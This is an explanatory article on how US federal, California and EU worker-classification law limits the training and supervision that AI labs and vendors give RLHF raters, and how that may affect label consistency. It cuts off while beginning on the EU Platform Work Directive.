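# How contractor classification law limits the control AI labs can exercise over human feedback raters

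## Why raters' legal status could affect the data they produce

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on the judgements of paid raters, who compare, score, correct and write model responses. Many raters in the United States work as independent contractors, which means the law treats them as running their own businesses and they lack most of the protections employees have, such as overtime pay. Their legal status depends on how the company and the rater actually deal with each other, not just on the contract they signed. Training, detailed instructions and close correction all count towards employee status, but companies usually rely on these same practices to get a few hundred people to judge the same thing in the same way. Classification law may therefore affect the data from which models learn what a good response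 is.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The best-known use of raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps.

Feedback collection begins when the model writes two responses to the same prompt. A rater reads both, applies the guideline (the document that explains how to judge them), and records which response is better as a preference label.

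Engineers then fit a second model, the reward model, to a large collection of these labels. The reward model takes a response and returns a number. In the usual set-up, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their two numbers:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until these predicted chances match the recorded labels as closely as possible.

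In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original. Raters never read most of those responses. The reward model scores them instead, and any confusion in the raters' labels carries over into its scores.

Under the formula, the gap between the two fitted rewards shrinks when raters agree less. If 90 of 100 labels favour A, the gap is the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2. If raters understand the guideline in different ways and only 60 labels favour A, the gap falls to about 0.4, and the policy earns much less extra reward for writing responses like A. The gap is the same whether the 40 labels for B came from raters who misread the guideline or from raters who sincerely preferred B.

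*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters who applied their harm judgements more consistently gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than less consistent raters did. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers filtered raters but did not train them, so the figure shows how much inconsistency can matter, but not how much instruction would reduce it.

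### What raters do besides comparing

Comparisons are now only part of the work, and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the trade, explains why. Chatbots trained on simple ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check automatically whether code runs. Financial analysis and advertising copy have no such test, so AI companies began paying professionals to write rubrics, which are detailed lists of what a good answer must contain.

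The report follows a rater under the pseudonym Katya, who found work through Mercor, a vendor (a company that recruits and manages raters for AI labs). Before she could start, Mercor required a signed contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined a project on which several hundred people wrote sample prompts, then an ideal answer to each, then the criteria that made the answer ideal. One task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. On her next project, which was closer to traditional rating, she graded real conversations between users and a chatbot on whether the chatbot had followed instructions and struck the right tone.

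Spending on raters has grown with their expertise. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor alone pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Raters also still do older tasks. Anthropic's July 2026 documentation for the model Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke a model into misbehaving).

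Consistency matters more in one respect when raters write rubrics, because a single rater's criteria can be used to grade many later responses, while a preference label is only one of many.

### Three ways to engage a rater

*Human Layer of AI* (Runyon, 2025), which draws on an interview with a human rights adviser, describes three main work arrangements for raters. Some are independent contractors who take tasks through a vendor's platform, some are employees of an outsourcing firm, and others are employed directly by the AI developer.

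One lab may use several of these arrangements, and its practice may change. For its 2022 research on RLHF, Anthropic recruited raters in the United States through two open marketplaces, Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) recounts that by the time of the Claude 3 models in 2024, the company described outside platforms as responsible for engaging and managing the workers. Anthropic also told Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) that it gets human-written data from internal teams as well as vendors. It did not name the vendors or disclose its current instructions to raters, so Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* awards no credit on either point. Outsiders therefore cannot compare how closely the lab directs its internal teams and its vendors' workers.

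Nobody has a reliable count of how many raters fall under each arrangement. The closest for the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. About a fifth of respondents were independent contractors, while 36% were full-time employees and 45% part-time employees, mostly of vendors such as Telus and GlobalLogic. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, so these shares may not match the industry. The survey still shows that a "contract rater" is not necessarily an independent contractor. A rater may work on Google's products through a vendor, with little job security, and still be that vendor's employee.

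Contractors in the survey had median hourly pay of $20.50, compared with $21 for full-time employees and $14.60 for part-time employees. The groups differ more in the other terms of their work than in hourly pay.

### What employee status brings

American usage names the two statuses after their tax forms: employees receive a W-2 and independent contractors a 1099. The Department of Labor's *Myths and Facts* lists what generally comes only with employment:

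- the minimum wage and overtime pay
- unpaid, job-protected family and medical leave
- certain protections against discrimination and retaliation
- workers' compensation for injuries, and unemployment insurance
- the employer's payment of half the Social Security and Medicare taxes

That half comes to 7.65% of ordinary wages. A contractor pays both halves.

Training time belongs on the list too, and for raters it may matter more than anything else there. Federal wage rules count an employee's training as paid working time unless it is voluntary, unrelated to the job, outside normal hours and free of productive work. A course on a rating guideline would rarely meet all four conditions. Contractors have no such rule behind them. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes platforms that make new raters finish long unpaid courses before they can take paid tasks, and in the survey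 by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 56% of contractors reported unpaid training, against 25% of employees and 10% of those employed full time. (That a quarter of employees reported it at all suggests that the rule does not enforce itself.)

Federal law stops an employer from shifting work expenses onto employees only when that would push their pay below the minimum wage or cut into their overtime pay. California requires employers to reimburse necessary work expenses, which for someone rating at home could include part of an internet or phone bill.

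In a hypothetical week, a vendor pays a rater $20 an hour for 45 hours of tasks and nothing for five more hours spent learning a new guideline. If the rater is a contractor, the week costs the vendor $900. If the rater is an employee at the same rate, all 50 hours count, the last ten at time and a half, so wages come to $1,100 and payroll tax adds $84. The total is almost a third higher, before any insurance, and much of the increase comes from paying for the five hours of training.

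A company that treats an employee as a contractor has misclassified that worker, even if the worker signed an agreement to be a contractor. The Department of Labor says that the label in the contract is irrelevant under federal wage law, and so is common practice in the industry. A worker's status can change over time. It can also differ between laws, because wage law tests for economic dependence, tax law tests for the right to control the work, and California presumes that workers are employees. The company may owe unpaid taxes, as well as back wages and overtime, which a federal court can double. California adds civil penalties if the misclassification was wilful.

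Small sums per person add up when a platform has thousands of raters. Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle misclassification claims, according to the law firm King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. In California, a plaintiff has filed a proposed class action against its competitor Surge AI over minimum wage, overtime and breaks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025).

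### The law does not ban training

No federal rule forbids a company to train an independent contractor, but the law treats training as evidence of whether the worker is a contractor or an employee. People in the business often describe this as a prohibition. *Why W2 Contract Employees Make Ideal Data Labelers*, published by the staffing company HireArt, incorrectly says, "Regulations prohibit clients from providing comprehensive training." HireArt sells the alternative, workers on W-2 contracts.

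For tax purposes, the IRS's *Topic no. 762, Independent contractor vs. employee* sorts evidence of a worker's status into three categories, all of which an examiner weighs. Instructions and training fall under "behavioral control". The other two categories cover money (who bears the expenses, who can make a profit or a loss) and the relationship between the parties, including how permanent it is and whether the work is a key part of the business. The Social Security Administration's *Are you trained on how to do your job?* is blunter, calling training by an experienced employee "a factor of control", especially when it is frequent, but that factor still has to be weighed with the others.

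*Independent Contractor Rules of Thumb*, from UNC Charlotte's legal office, includes a checklist with items headed "No instructions" and "No training". The text under the second heading states only that contractors typically do not receive training. Readers who skim the headings could mistake them for rules against instructing or training contractors.

Training raters is legal, so a lab or its vendor can train them as much as it likes if it accepts that they may be employees, with the wages and taxes that follow. The IRS runs a voluntary programme that gives partial tax relief to eligible companies that reclassify their workers as employees. Elsewhere, HireArt makes the narrower and more defensible point that employment allows training and feedback without the "legal ambiguity" of directing 1099 workers.

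### The argument from contractor status to inconsistent data

The law may still affect the data without forbidding anything, if companies avoid training and supervising raters to keep them from being classified as employees. This argument has four premises.

1. *To get consistent labels, a company must train its raters, correct them and hold them to one guideline.* Casper and colleagues write that RLHF at scale requires selecting and instructing raters. Labs have differed on how far to go. OpenAI chose raters for their agreement with its researchers, whereas Anthropic in 2022 preferred, in words that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes, to "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit".

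2. *The law counts training, correction and a binding guideline as evidence of employment.* A company that gives frequent instruction and checks whether raters follow it is showing that it wants the work done in a particular way, which is what the tests for control look for.

3. *By holding back, a company preserves its raters' contractor status.* This asks more of the law than that training should count as evidence. Leaving out the training has to make a difference to the outcome, so the remaining facts, such as who sets the pay and whether raters have other clients, must not already add up to employment.

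4. *Companies do hold back, and they do it for this reason.* Some at least promise to. HumanSignal, which makes labelling software, tells workers in its platform terms that it will not "direct, control, or supervise" them in their tasks. The premise is about motive as well as conduct, however, and a company might skimp on training simply to save money. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and most of those respondents were employees.

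By this argument, RLHF data is less consistent than it would be if companies could train the same raters without legal risk. The argument is only about consistency, so the labels may still be wrong, for example if a company trains its raters to follow a bad guideline.

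## Control over the result and control over the method of work

Whether a company can protect its raters' contractor status by training them less depends on what the law counts as control. Anyone who hires a contractor has some control. A painter is still running a business even though the homeowner chooses the colour, the number of coats and the finishing date, and can refuse to pay for a streaky wall. The relationship starts to look like employment when the homeowner also chooses the brushes, decides which wall to paint first, and stands behind the painter correcting the strokes.

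In legal terms, deciding the colour and the date is control over the result of the work, and deciding the brushes and strokes is control over its means, or method. A contractor who agrees to deliver a result chooses how to produce it and bears any loss from a bad choice. An employee follows the employer's method, and if that method is slow, the employer pays for the extra hours.

The distinction comes from the common law of accidents. A master who could direct how a servant drove a cart was liable if the servant ran someone over, while the customer of an independent carrier usually was not. Tax law still uses a version of that test. Federal wage law uses a broader test, economic dependence, but control over the work is one of the main factors courts consider.

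Control over the result becomes harder to distinguish from control over the method as specifications get longer. A client who asks for "a white wall" leaves the painter free to choose how to paint it. A client who asks for "a white wall with horizontal strokes three centimetres wide, the last of them beside the door" is also describing a finished wall, but only one way of painting will produce it. In rating, this difficulty arises even with fairly short specifications, because what a rater delivers is itself a judgement.

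### Control that a company never uses

Under the IRS's guidance, *Behavioral control*, a worker is an employee if the company has the right to control the worker, even if it never gives an order.

The IRS looks at whether a business has kept the power to dictate how the work is done, even if it never uses that power. Suppose two vendors engage raters and never correct them. One vendor's contract lets it change the working procedure at any time and send raters back for retraining, while the other's permanently leaves procedure to the rater. The raters' working days would look identical, but the first vendor has the weaker claim that its raters are contractors.

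If only actual orders counted, a company could avoid a finding of control by engaging people who already knew what it wanted, saying nothing, and dropping anyone who deviated. Because the power to give orders also counts, a company isn't necessarily safe just because it trains no one. For tax purposes, giving no instructions helps much less if the company keeps the power to give them later. A promise not to supervise, like the one in HumanSignal's platform terms, is at least an attempt to give up that power, though it helps little if managers supervise anyway.

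### What the IRS looks for

The IRS divides the evidence on behavioural control into four kinds: the type of instructions a business gives, how detailed they are, how it evaluates the work, and the training it provides.

The IRS's examples of instructions cover when and where to work, which tools to use, whom to hire as help, where to buy supplies, which person must do a given task, and in what order to do things. A business owner would normally make all of these choices. None of these examples describes the finished work, so a customer can set strict requirements for it without giving the kind of instruction the IRS means.

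The more detailed the instructions, the more control the business exercises and the more likely the worker is an employee. The IRS allows for differences in how much instruction jobs need. Some tasks are so simple that nobody needs instructions, and a business may know too little to instruct a highly specialised professional, such as a civil rights attorney, on legal reasoning. A lack of instructions is therefore weaker evidence of contractor status than it seems, so the IRS looks at who has the right to decide the details of the work.

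Under the guidance, an evaluation system that measures the details of how someone works points to employment, while one that measures only the end result can point to either employment or contractor status. A company that switches from watching people work to inspecting what they hand in therefore removes a piece of evidence that they are employees, but does not gain evidence that they are contractors.

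The IRS uses its firmest language about training. It says that training someone in how to do the job is "strong evidence" of employment, because it shows that the business wants the job done in a particular way. Periodic or continuing training in procedures and methods is "even stronger evidence". The IRS says independent contractors ordinarily use their own methods.

A single briefing at the start counts against contractor status, and follow-up sessions to catch misunderstandings count against it more. This makes it difficult for anyone who needs many contractors to work alike. What counts as training is open to some argument. Telling a contractor what the customer wants to receive arguably only specifies the result, while practising a procedure until everybody performs it identically is training in method on any reading. Other facts can still outweigh even strong evidence of control.

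### Economic dependence in federal wage law

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 sets federal minimum wage and overtime rules, and it defines employing someone to include "suffering or permitting" that person to work. This definition is broader than the common-law standard, according to a Department of Labor fact sheet, so it covers people whom the common law would treat as contractors. In guidance issued during the Obama administration, the Department of Labor (2015) concluded that most workers are employees under the Act.

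Courts developed the economic reality test to apply this broad definition. Under the test, workers are employees if they depend economically on the company for work, rather than being in business for themselves. Much of the test goes back to *Rutherford Food v. McComb*, a 1947 Supreme Court case about men who cut meat from bones at one stage of a slaughterhouse line. They worked under a contract, owned their tools and shared a payment based on the weight of meat they produced. The plant's managers watched them closely. The Court held that they were employees. Their job was one step in an integrated unit of production, and their earnings depended on working efficiently, which the Court thought was more like piecework than running an enterprise.

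The Department of Labor (2026) announced a new version of the test on 19 November 2026, after receiving more than 16,000 comments on a proposal from February. The final rule takes effect on 22 January 2027. It replaces a rule from 2024 with an analysis "substantially similar" to one that the first Trump administration adopted in 2021. It has two core factors:

- the nature and degree of control over the work
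- the worker's opportunity for profit or loss based on initiative or investment

Other factors may also help determine whether a worker is an employee or a contractor, including how much skill the work requires, how permanent the relationship is, and whether the work is part of an integrated unit of production. The Department gives 14 worked examples, including a new one on digital platform workers.

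The two core factors typically carry more weight than the others. When both support the same classification, there is a "substantial likelihood" that it is correct, according to J News Network's *Labor Department finalizes rule restoring streamlined test* (2026). The 2021 rule had the same structure. Under that rule, the remaining factors were "highly unlikely" to outweigh the two core ones together, according to a Federal Register notice (2024). The 2024 rule instead has six main factors and gives none of them a fixed weight. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Department of Labor Independent Contractor Rule* (2026) summarises the Department's complaint that this approach created uncertainty and made the factors overlap.

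A company that stops supervising workers strengthens its case for contractor status on only one of the two core factors, control over the work. The other, opportunity for profit or loss, concerns whether a worker can earn more through business decisions, such as negotiating a price, investing in equipment or hiring help. Smith, Gambrell & Russell explain that under the February proposal, someone who can earn more only by working more hours looks like an employee. The 2024 rule is similar, in that choosing to take more jobs at a fixed rate generally does not show managerial skill. If a company gives up all supervision but sets a fixed rate, the two core factors may therefore conflict, and the secondary factors can then determine the worker's status.

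The rule does not change how the IRS classifies workers or override state law, including California's presumption of employment. A vendor whose raters count as contractors under the new federal wage test could still owe payroll tax under the IRS's test or wages under a state test.

The rule also does not bind the courts. The law firm Duane Morris (2026) points to *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes and requires judges to exercise their own "independent judgment". A judge may find the Department's reading persuasive or may keep applying the circuit's earlier cases.

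The rule is still useful to companies because, as Reed Smith's *DOL proposes new rule on independent contractor classification* (2026) notes, employers who rely on it in good faith have a defence. The Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947 protects an employer from liability for federal back wages if it followed the Department's written interpretation in good faith, even if a court later rejects that interpretation. The employer must have actually complied with the interpretation, and the defence does not apply to claims under state law.

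The Department stopped enforcing the 2024 rule in May 2025, according to OneDigital's *DOL Publishes Final Rule for FLSA Independent Contractor Classification*, but the rule has stayed in effect for workers who bring their own lawsuits. Government investigators and private plaintiffs have been working from different guidance for a year and a half, and will until 22 January.

### Whether a quality standard is control

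The federal rules differ most on quality control, which is also where a company that buys judgements has the most at stake. The text of the 2024 rule is in *Employee or Independent Contractor Classification Under the Fair Labor Standards Act* (2024) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

| | 2021 rule | 2024 rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-control standards | Not control, if they are agreed contract terms of a kind typical between businesses | May indicate control when they go beyond what a specific law requires | The February proposal repeats the 2021 wording; the Department's summary of the final rule does not mention it |
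| Powers the company reserves but does not use | Less relevant than actual practice | Count as part of the company's control | Less relevant than actual practice |
| Dependence on the company's training | Points to employment, under a secondary factor | Points to employment, under one of six unranked factors | Skill is again a secondary factor |

Under the 2021 rule, requiring a worker to meet "contractually agreed-upon deadlines or quality control standards" does not count for or against employee status. The same is true of requirements to carry insurance, meet safety standards and obey the law. The reasoning is that businesses routinely impose such terms on each other, as a supermarket does when it rejects a farmer's bruised apples.

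The sentence exempts only quality standards from counting as control, and only if the parties agreed to them in their contract and they are typical of dealings between businesses as opposed to employment. A criterion that a project manager posts to a chat channel and reverses two days later may not count as agreed in the contract. Setting people's hours or stopping them from working for competitors still counts as control.

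Under the 2024 rule, only steps taken solely to comply with a specific law are sure not to count as control. Steps that serve a company's own quality control or customer service standards "may be indicative of control", so a court can still give a modest check little weight. But the rule also counts electronic supervision as evidence of control, so if a company enforces its standards by monitoring screens, both the standards and the monitoring can count against it.

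The 2026 proposal returns to the 2021 approach. Butler Snow's *Revisiting Independent Contractor Classification* reports that the proposal, in nearly the same words as the 2021 rule, excludes contractual deadlines and quality control standards from the relevant kind of control. The final rule probably keeps this language, since the Department calls its final analysis substantially similar to the 2021 version. But the Department also says it made "modifications and enhancements" after reading the comments, and the only ones its summary names are new examples, so a vendor should check the final wording before relying on it.

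The Department also now treats actual practice as more relevant than what is "contractually or theoretically possible". A vendor that reserves the right to retrain its raters but never does so will therefore have a better case that they are contractors under the new wage rule than under the IRS's test, even with the same contract. The principle can also work against companies, because a contract that lets raters negotiate their pay does not help much if no rater has ever succeeded in doing so.

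In the wage rules of 2021 and 2024, unlike in the IRS's approach, training falls mainly under skill. A worker who needs the company's training to do the job looks less like an independent business. Under the 2021 structure, and presumably the new one, training is therefore a secondary consideration unless it becomes day-to-day direction of the work.

### Two groups of cable installers

The rules disagree on a point that had already divided the courts. Two federal appeals courts considered cable installers whose companies had inspected their work and docked their pay for mistakes, and the courts reached opposite conclusions.

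In *Chao v. Mid-Atlantic Installation Services* (2001), the Secretary of Labor argued that a company owed its installers overtime. The company gave them routes each day, required them to follow technical specifications and charged them for jobs that fell short. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, held that the installers were independent contractors. They could do the day's jobs in any order and attend to personal business in between. They supplied their own trucks, tools and insurance, and could hire and manage their own helpers. The court considered the quality checks similar to those any company makes on a subcontractor. It also counted the charges for bad work in the company's favour, because installers could make more profit by working skilfully and avoiding them.

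In *Scantland v. Jeffry Knight, Inc.* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, considered technicians who installed and repaired cable and internet connections. They too supplied vehicles and tools and lost pay for work that failed inspection. But they said they could not turn down a job without risking punishment, had to report their arrivals and departures through the day, and in practice could not work for anyone else. The company had trained most of them in the trade, partly by sending them out with experienced technicians. On average, they had stayed more than five years.

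A lower court had ruled for the company without a trial. The Eleventh Circuit reversed because the technicians would be employees if their version of events was true. It did not decide whether they were employees, since a jury might have believed the company instead.

The Maryland installers had more say over their day and could grow by taking on helpers, while the Florida technicians could do little to raise their income except complete more of the jobs the company assigned them. The Florida company also monitored its technicians continuously and had taught them most of the skills that might have made them independent. A quality check is weak evidence of employment when workers otherwise run their own operation, but much stronger evidence when the company also sets their hours, their workload and how they learn the job.

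The facts do not fully explain why the courts differed, though. Both groups of technicians brought trucks and tools, which the Fourth Circuit treated as a real investment and the Eleventh Circuit as a slight one, partly because many technicians would own a suitable vehicle anyway. The courts also disagreed about whether a company's reasons for exercising control matter. The company in Florida argued that its controls came from the nature of the business, since its client expected proper installations at agreed times. The Eleventh Circuit thought the reason did not matter. If a business needs that much control over its workers, the court wrote, it "must hire employees, not independent contractors".

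For AI labs, this is probably the most important sentence in either opinion. A lab can truthfully say that it needs close supervision because inconsistent labels are useless to it, but under *Scantland* that is no defence and, if anything, is an admission of control. *Chao* is more favourable to labs but has less authority, because the Fourth Circuit left the opinion unpublished and later panels of the same court do not have to follow it. The 2021 rule is closer to *Chao* and the 2024 rule to *Scantland*. The Department cannot overrule an appeals court, so *Scantland* will still apply to companies in Florida after 22 January.

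### FedEx and the very detailed result

If a company can safely control results but risks having its contractors reclassified as employees when it controls methods, it has an incentive to describe its control over methods as control over results. FedEx tried this in *Alexander v. FedEx Ground* (2014), a case involving about 2,300 people who delivered packages in California between 2000 and 2007. Their contract described them as independent contractors who decided the manner and means of reaching the results.

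The same contract and FedEx's policies also required drivers to wear a FedEx uniform and meet grooming standards, and a manager could keep a driver off the road for failing to. Their trucks had to be a particular shade of white, with shelves of set dimensions. FedEx chose which packages they delivered and on which days, and it arranged workloads to fill 9.5 to 11 hours. Managers rode along to observe and evaluate drivers. FedEx argued that all this described the service it was buying, a professional-looking delivery at the right time.

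The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, rejected that argument because no jury could reasonably see a driver's clothing and grooming as part of the result of delivering a package. It applied California's test of the time, which turned mainly on the right to control, and held that the drivers were employees as a matter of law, leaving nothing for a jury to decide on that question. FedEx had left drivers some freedom, such as over their routes and the order of their deliveries, but the court said that control did not have to extend to every detail. The following year, FedEx agreed to pay $228 million to settle.

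In 2009, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered similar contracts and held that FedEx drivers in Massachusetts were contractors under the law on union organising. It put more weight on the drivers' opportunities to act as entrepreneurs by hiring others, taking on several routes or selling a route. The Ninth Circuit gave those rights less weight, partly because drivers needed FedEx's consent to use them.

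In courts that follow *Alexander*, a lab cannot turn control over method into control over the result merely by moving an instruction from a training manual into a product specification. A guideline that accepted a preference label only if the rater had read the shorter response first and spent at least four minutes on the pair would specify the rater's method, whatever the contract called it.

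## Laws that presume employment in California and the European Union

The argument's third premise was that a company preserves its raters' contractor status by holding back on training and supervision. This is at least plausible under the federal tests, which give control a lot of weight. It is much less plausible in California, where the law presumes that anyone who works for pay is an employee. To rebut that presumption, a company has to prove three things, only one of which is about control. The European Union has also adopted a presumption of employment, but it depends on evidence of control, so holding back could still help a company there.

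### The ABC test

Dynamex, a same-day courier company, employed its California drivers until 2004, when it made them all contractors to save money. The drivers could generally choose their days and routes, turn down a delivery, hire someone else to make it, and drive for a competitor. One of them, Charles Lee, worked for Dynamex for 15 days and then sued on behalf of all the drivers, arguing that they did the same work they had done as employees.

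The California Supreme Court's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018) allowed the class action to go ahead and adopted a new test, the ABC test, for the state's rules on minimum wages, hours and breaks. In September 2019 the governor signed a bill, AB 5, that applied the test to the Labor Code and unemployment insurance as well, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5*. Under section 2775 of the California Labor Code, a person who provides labour or services for pay is an employee unless the hiring company demonstrates all of the following:

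- A: the worker is free from the company's control and direction in doing the work, both under the contract and in fact
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the company's business
- C: the worker regularly runs an independent business, or practises an independent trade or occupation, of the same kind as the work

If a rater sues for overtime and the vendor proves A and C but not B, the rater is an employee. Judges can consider the conditions in any order. The California Supreme Court suggested that starting with B or C will often be best, since they can be easier to settle than whether the vendor had too much control. A court could therefore find that a rater is an employee without considering how the vendor trained its raters.

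Condition A resembles the older control tests, and a company can fail it even if it barely supervises its workers. The court cited a Vermont case about a children's clothing company that supplied yarn and patterns to knitters who worked at home, on their own machines and schedules. Vermont's highest court held that the company had not shown that the knitters were free from its control, because the patterns specified how to knit each garment. A rating guideline is a little like a knitting pattern, so a vendor that never speaks to its raters may still have trouble meeting condition A. In another Vermont case, a construction company met the condition. Its worker, a specialist in historic buildings, worked unsupervised, bought the materials, and had turned down a job with the company to stay independent.

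Condition C requires the worker to already have a separate business, so it isn't enough that the company lets its workers take other clients. The court looked for the usual steps in setting up a business, such as incorporating, getting a licence or advertising to the public. A rater who recently joined a vendor's website and accepted a contractor agreement has probably taken none of these steps.

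The court wanted a simpler test because neither side can easily predict the result when a judge weighs many factors together, and because a company can adjust its working conditions with those factors in mind to avoid its obligations. For example, a company could withhold training from raters to keep them looking like contractors.

### Why a vendor can fail without supervising anyone

Condition B undermines the third premise most. The court described its purpose as "independent of the question of control". In the court's examples, a plumber who fixes a leak in a shop's bathroom is not doing the shop's usual business, but a seamstress who sews dresses at home, using cloth and patterns from a clothing manufacturer that will sell them, is doing the manufacturer's, even though nobody watches her sew.

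A vendor's raters look much more like the seamstress. Suppose a vendor sells a lab 100,000 preference labels and pays raters to produce them. It gives the raters no training course or feedback and lets them work whenever they want. This helps the vendor meet condition A but not condition B, because the raters produce what the vendor sells. In *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023), the law firm Seyfarth, which represents employers, calls condition B "particularly difficult" for a business. CWCI, a research institute for California's workers' compensation insurers, similarly wrote in its commentary on *Dynamex* that control may have become the least critical of the three conditions, since workers can win more easily on the other two.

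A vendor's best reply is that its business is running software that introduces labs to freelancers, who do the rating. Courts have been sceptical of arguments like this. In a Maine case that the California Supreme Court cited, a company that managed timber argued that cutting trees was outside its usual business because it owned no harvesting equipment. The Maine court disagreed because cutting timber was an integral part of what the company did. In *Dynamex*, the California court noted that the company found the customers, set the rates they paid, told drivers where to go and tracked the packages. A vendor that finds the labs, sets the price and distributes the tasks is in a similar position.

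A vendor's description of itself can also count as evidence. Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions* notes that California copied its version of condition B from Massachusetts, where some courts have considered how a company defines its own business. A vendor that advertises "human feedback from experts" to labs will find it hard to convince a judge that it only sells software. A marketplace where raters and labs find each other and agree on their own prices would have a better case.

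If a vendor fails condition B, its raters are employees under California wage law whether or not it trains them, so that law gives it no reason to withhold training. The vendor could still have a reason to do so, because the federal tax and wage tests apply separately and do consider control.

### Labs that engage raters directly

The answer is less clear for a lab that contracts with raters directly. The lab sells access to a model, and its customers never see the preference labels.

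There is a good argument that rating is still part of the lab's usual business. The labels go into the product, as the seamstress's stitching goes into the dress, and a lab that uses RLHF needs new ones regularly. The Maine court distinguished work that is "merely incidental" to a business from work that is an integral part of it. A lab that advertises its model as helpful and harmless would have difficulty arguing that the judgements behind those qualities are incidental. Seyfarth adds that contractors' work is likely to fall within the usual course of business if their role is comparable to that of existing employees. Anthropic, for example, has said that it gets human-written data from internal teams as well as vendors. If a lab's employees do the same rating work as its contractors, the lab will find it difficult to show that the work is outside its business.

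However, most businesses buy things they need without being in the business of making them. The California Supreme Court accepted that delivering a product may or may not be part of the seller's usual business. It cited a 1947 case in which the US Supreme Court split five to four over whether a coal company's truck drivers were employees, though under a different test. A lab could argue that it sells models as the coal company sold coal, and that rating is a service it buys. The Vermont construction case also helps labs. The company met condition B because restoring historic buildings took special equipment and expertise that it lacked and did not need for its usual work.

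Neither *Dynamex* nor section 2775 settles whether rating is outside the usual course of a lab's business, as condition B requires for contractor status. Under *Dynamex*, the argument for employment seems stronger for raters who compare chatbot responses week after week, because their work is a routine step in making the product. A lab has a much better argument for contractor status if it asks a specialist in maritime law to check one set of answers. It would still have to prove condition A, that the specialist is free from its control, which depends partly on training and supervision, and condition C, that the specialist has an established business of the same kind.

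### The exemptions and the older Borello test

California lawmakers exempted some working relationships from the ABC test. When an exemption applies, courts use the multi-factor test from *Borello*, a 1989 California Supreme Court decision, according to guidance from UC San Diego. The main factor is the company's right to control the work. Others include the worker's skill, investment and chance of profit, and whether the work is part of the company's regular business.

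Companies can also struggle to show that workers are contractors under *Borello*. In that case, the court found that cucumber harvesters working under "share farmer" agreements were employees, even though the grower let them pick largely as they liked. The work was simple enough to need little supervision, and the grower controlled the operation as a whole. The court also refused to let a business divide its production into small steps and then deny that it controlled how workers did each one. That reasoning could apply to rating work that a vendor has divided into two-minute comparisons.

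Section 2776 exempts contracts between genuine businesses, including sole proprietors. According to CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, the hiring company must meet every criterion on a list, including that the worker is free from its control. The worker must also advertise to the public, be able to negotiate rates, and generally provide the service to the hiring company rather than to its customers. This last requirement poses a problem for a vendor because its raters produce labels for its customers, the labs.

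Section 2777 covers referral agencies, which connect clients with people such as tutors, consultants and dog walkers. The agency cannot control how these people do the work or penalise them for turning down a client. The people it refers must set or negotiate their own rates, or be free to reject the client's. A vendor that fixes the rate for each task would not meet this last condition.

Section 2778 exempts certain professional services, including some work by freelance writers, editors and translators. A vendor might try to use this exemption for raters who write model answers. State Fund, a workers' compensation insurer in California, lists conditions such as a business location separate from the hiring company and a business licence where the local authority requires one. The worker must also regularly use discretion and independent judgement, which is harder to show the more detailed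 the guideline is.

### A lawyer with several clients

Suppose a lawyer in Sacramento has a solo practice, a home office, a business licence, and a website offering to evaluate legal AI. The lawyer rates legal answers for two labs and a legal publisher, and negotiated $300 an hour with each. This lawyer has as good a claim to be running a business as almost any other rater.

If the lawyer then works for a vendor that sells the ratings to a lab, the vendor has the same problem with condition B as before, because rating is what it sells. The business-to-business exemption probably fails because the ratings are for the vendor's customer. California separately exempts licensed lawyers, but only while they are practising law, and grading a chatbot's answers arguably isn't legal practice, since no client receives advice. The lawyer may well be the vendor's employee, even if the vendor provides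 no training.

A lab that deals with the lawyer directly has a stronger case for contractor status. If it gives the lawyer answers to rate, a list of criteria and a deadline, it can plausibly meet the conditions in section 2776, and *Borello* would then probably favour contractor status. But if it sends the lawyer on a week-long course in its rating procedure, sets daily shifts and corrects each batch of labels, the lawyer is no longer free from its control. The lab then loses the exemption, the ABC test applies again, and the lab now fails condition A.

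A recent law graduate on the same project who has no practice and no other clients doesn't qualify for the business-to-business exemption and fails condition C. Leaving out the course therefore wouldn't let the lab classify the graduate as a contractor.

In California, then, the third premise works for established professionals who contract directly with a lab, but hardly at all for ordinary raters on a vendor's platform. Labs are paying more for professionals, so this group may matter more than its size suggests. These raters know their subject, but they may not know how a particular lab wants them to score an answer that is correct but badly explained.

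### Whom the EU directive covers

A directive is an EU law that each member state has to write into its own national law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, deals with "digital labour platforms". A company is one if its service meets all four requirements:

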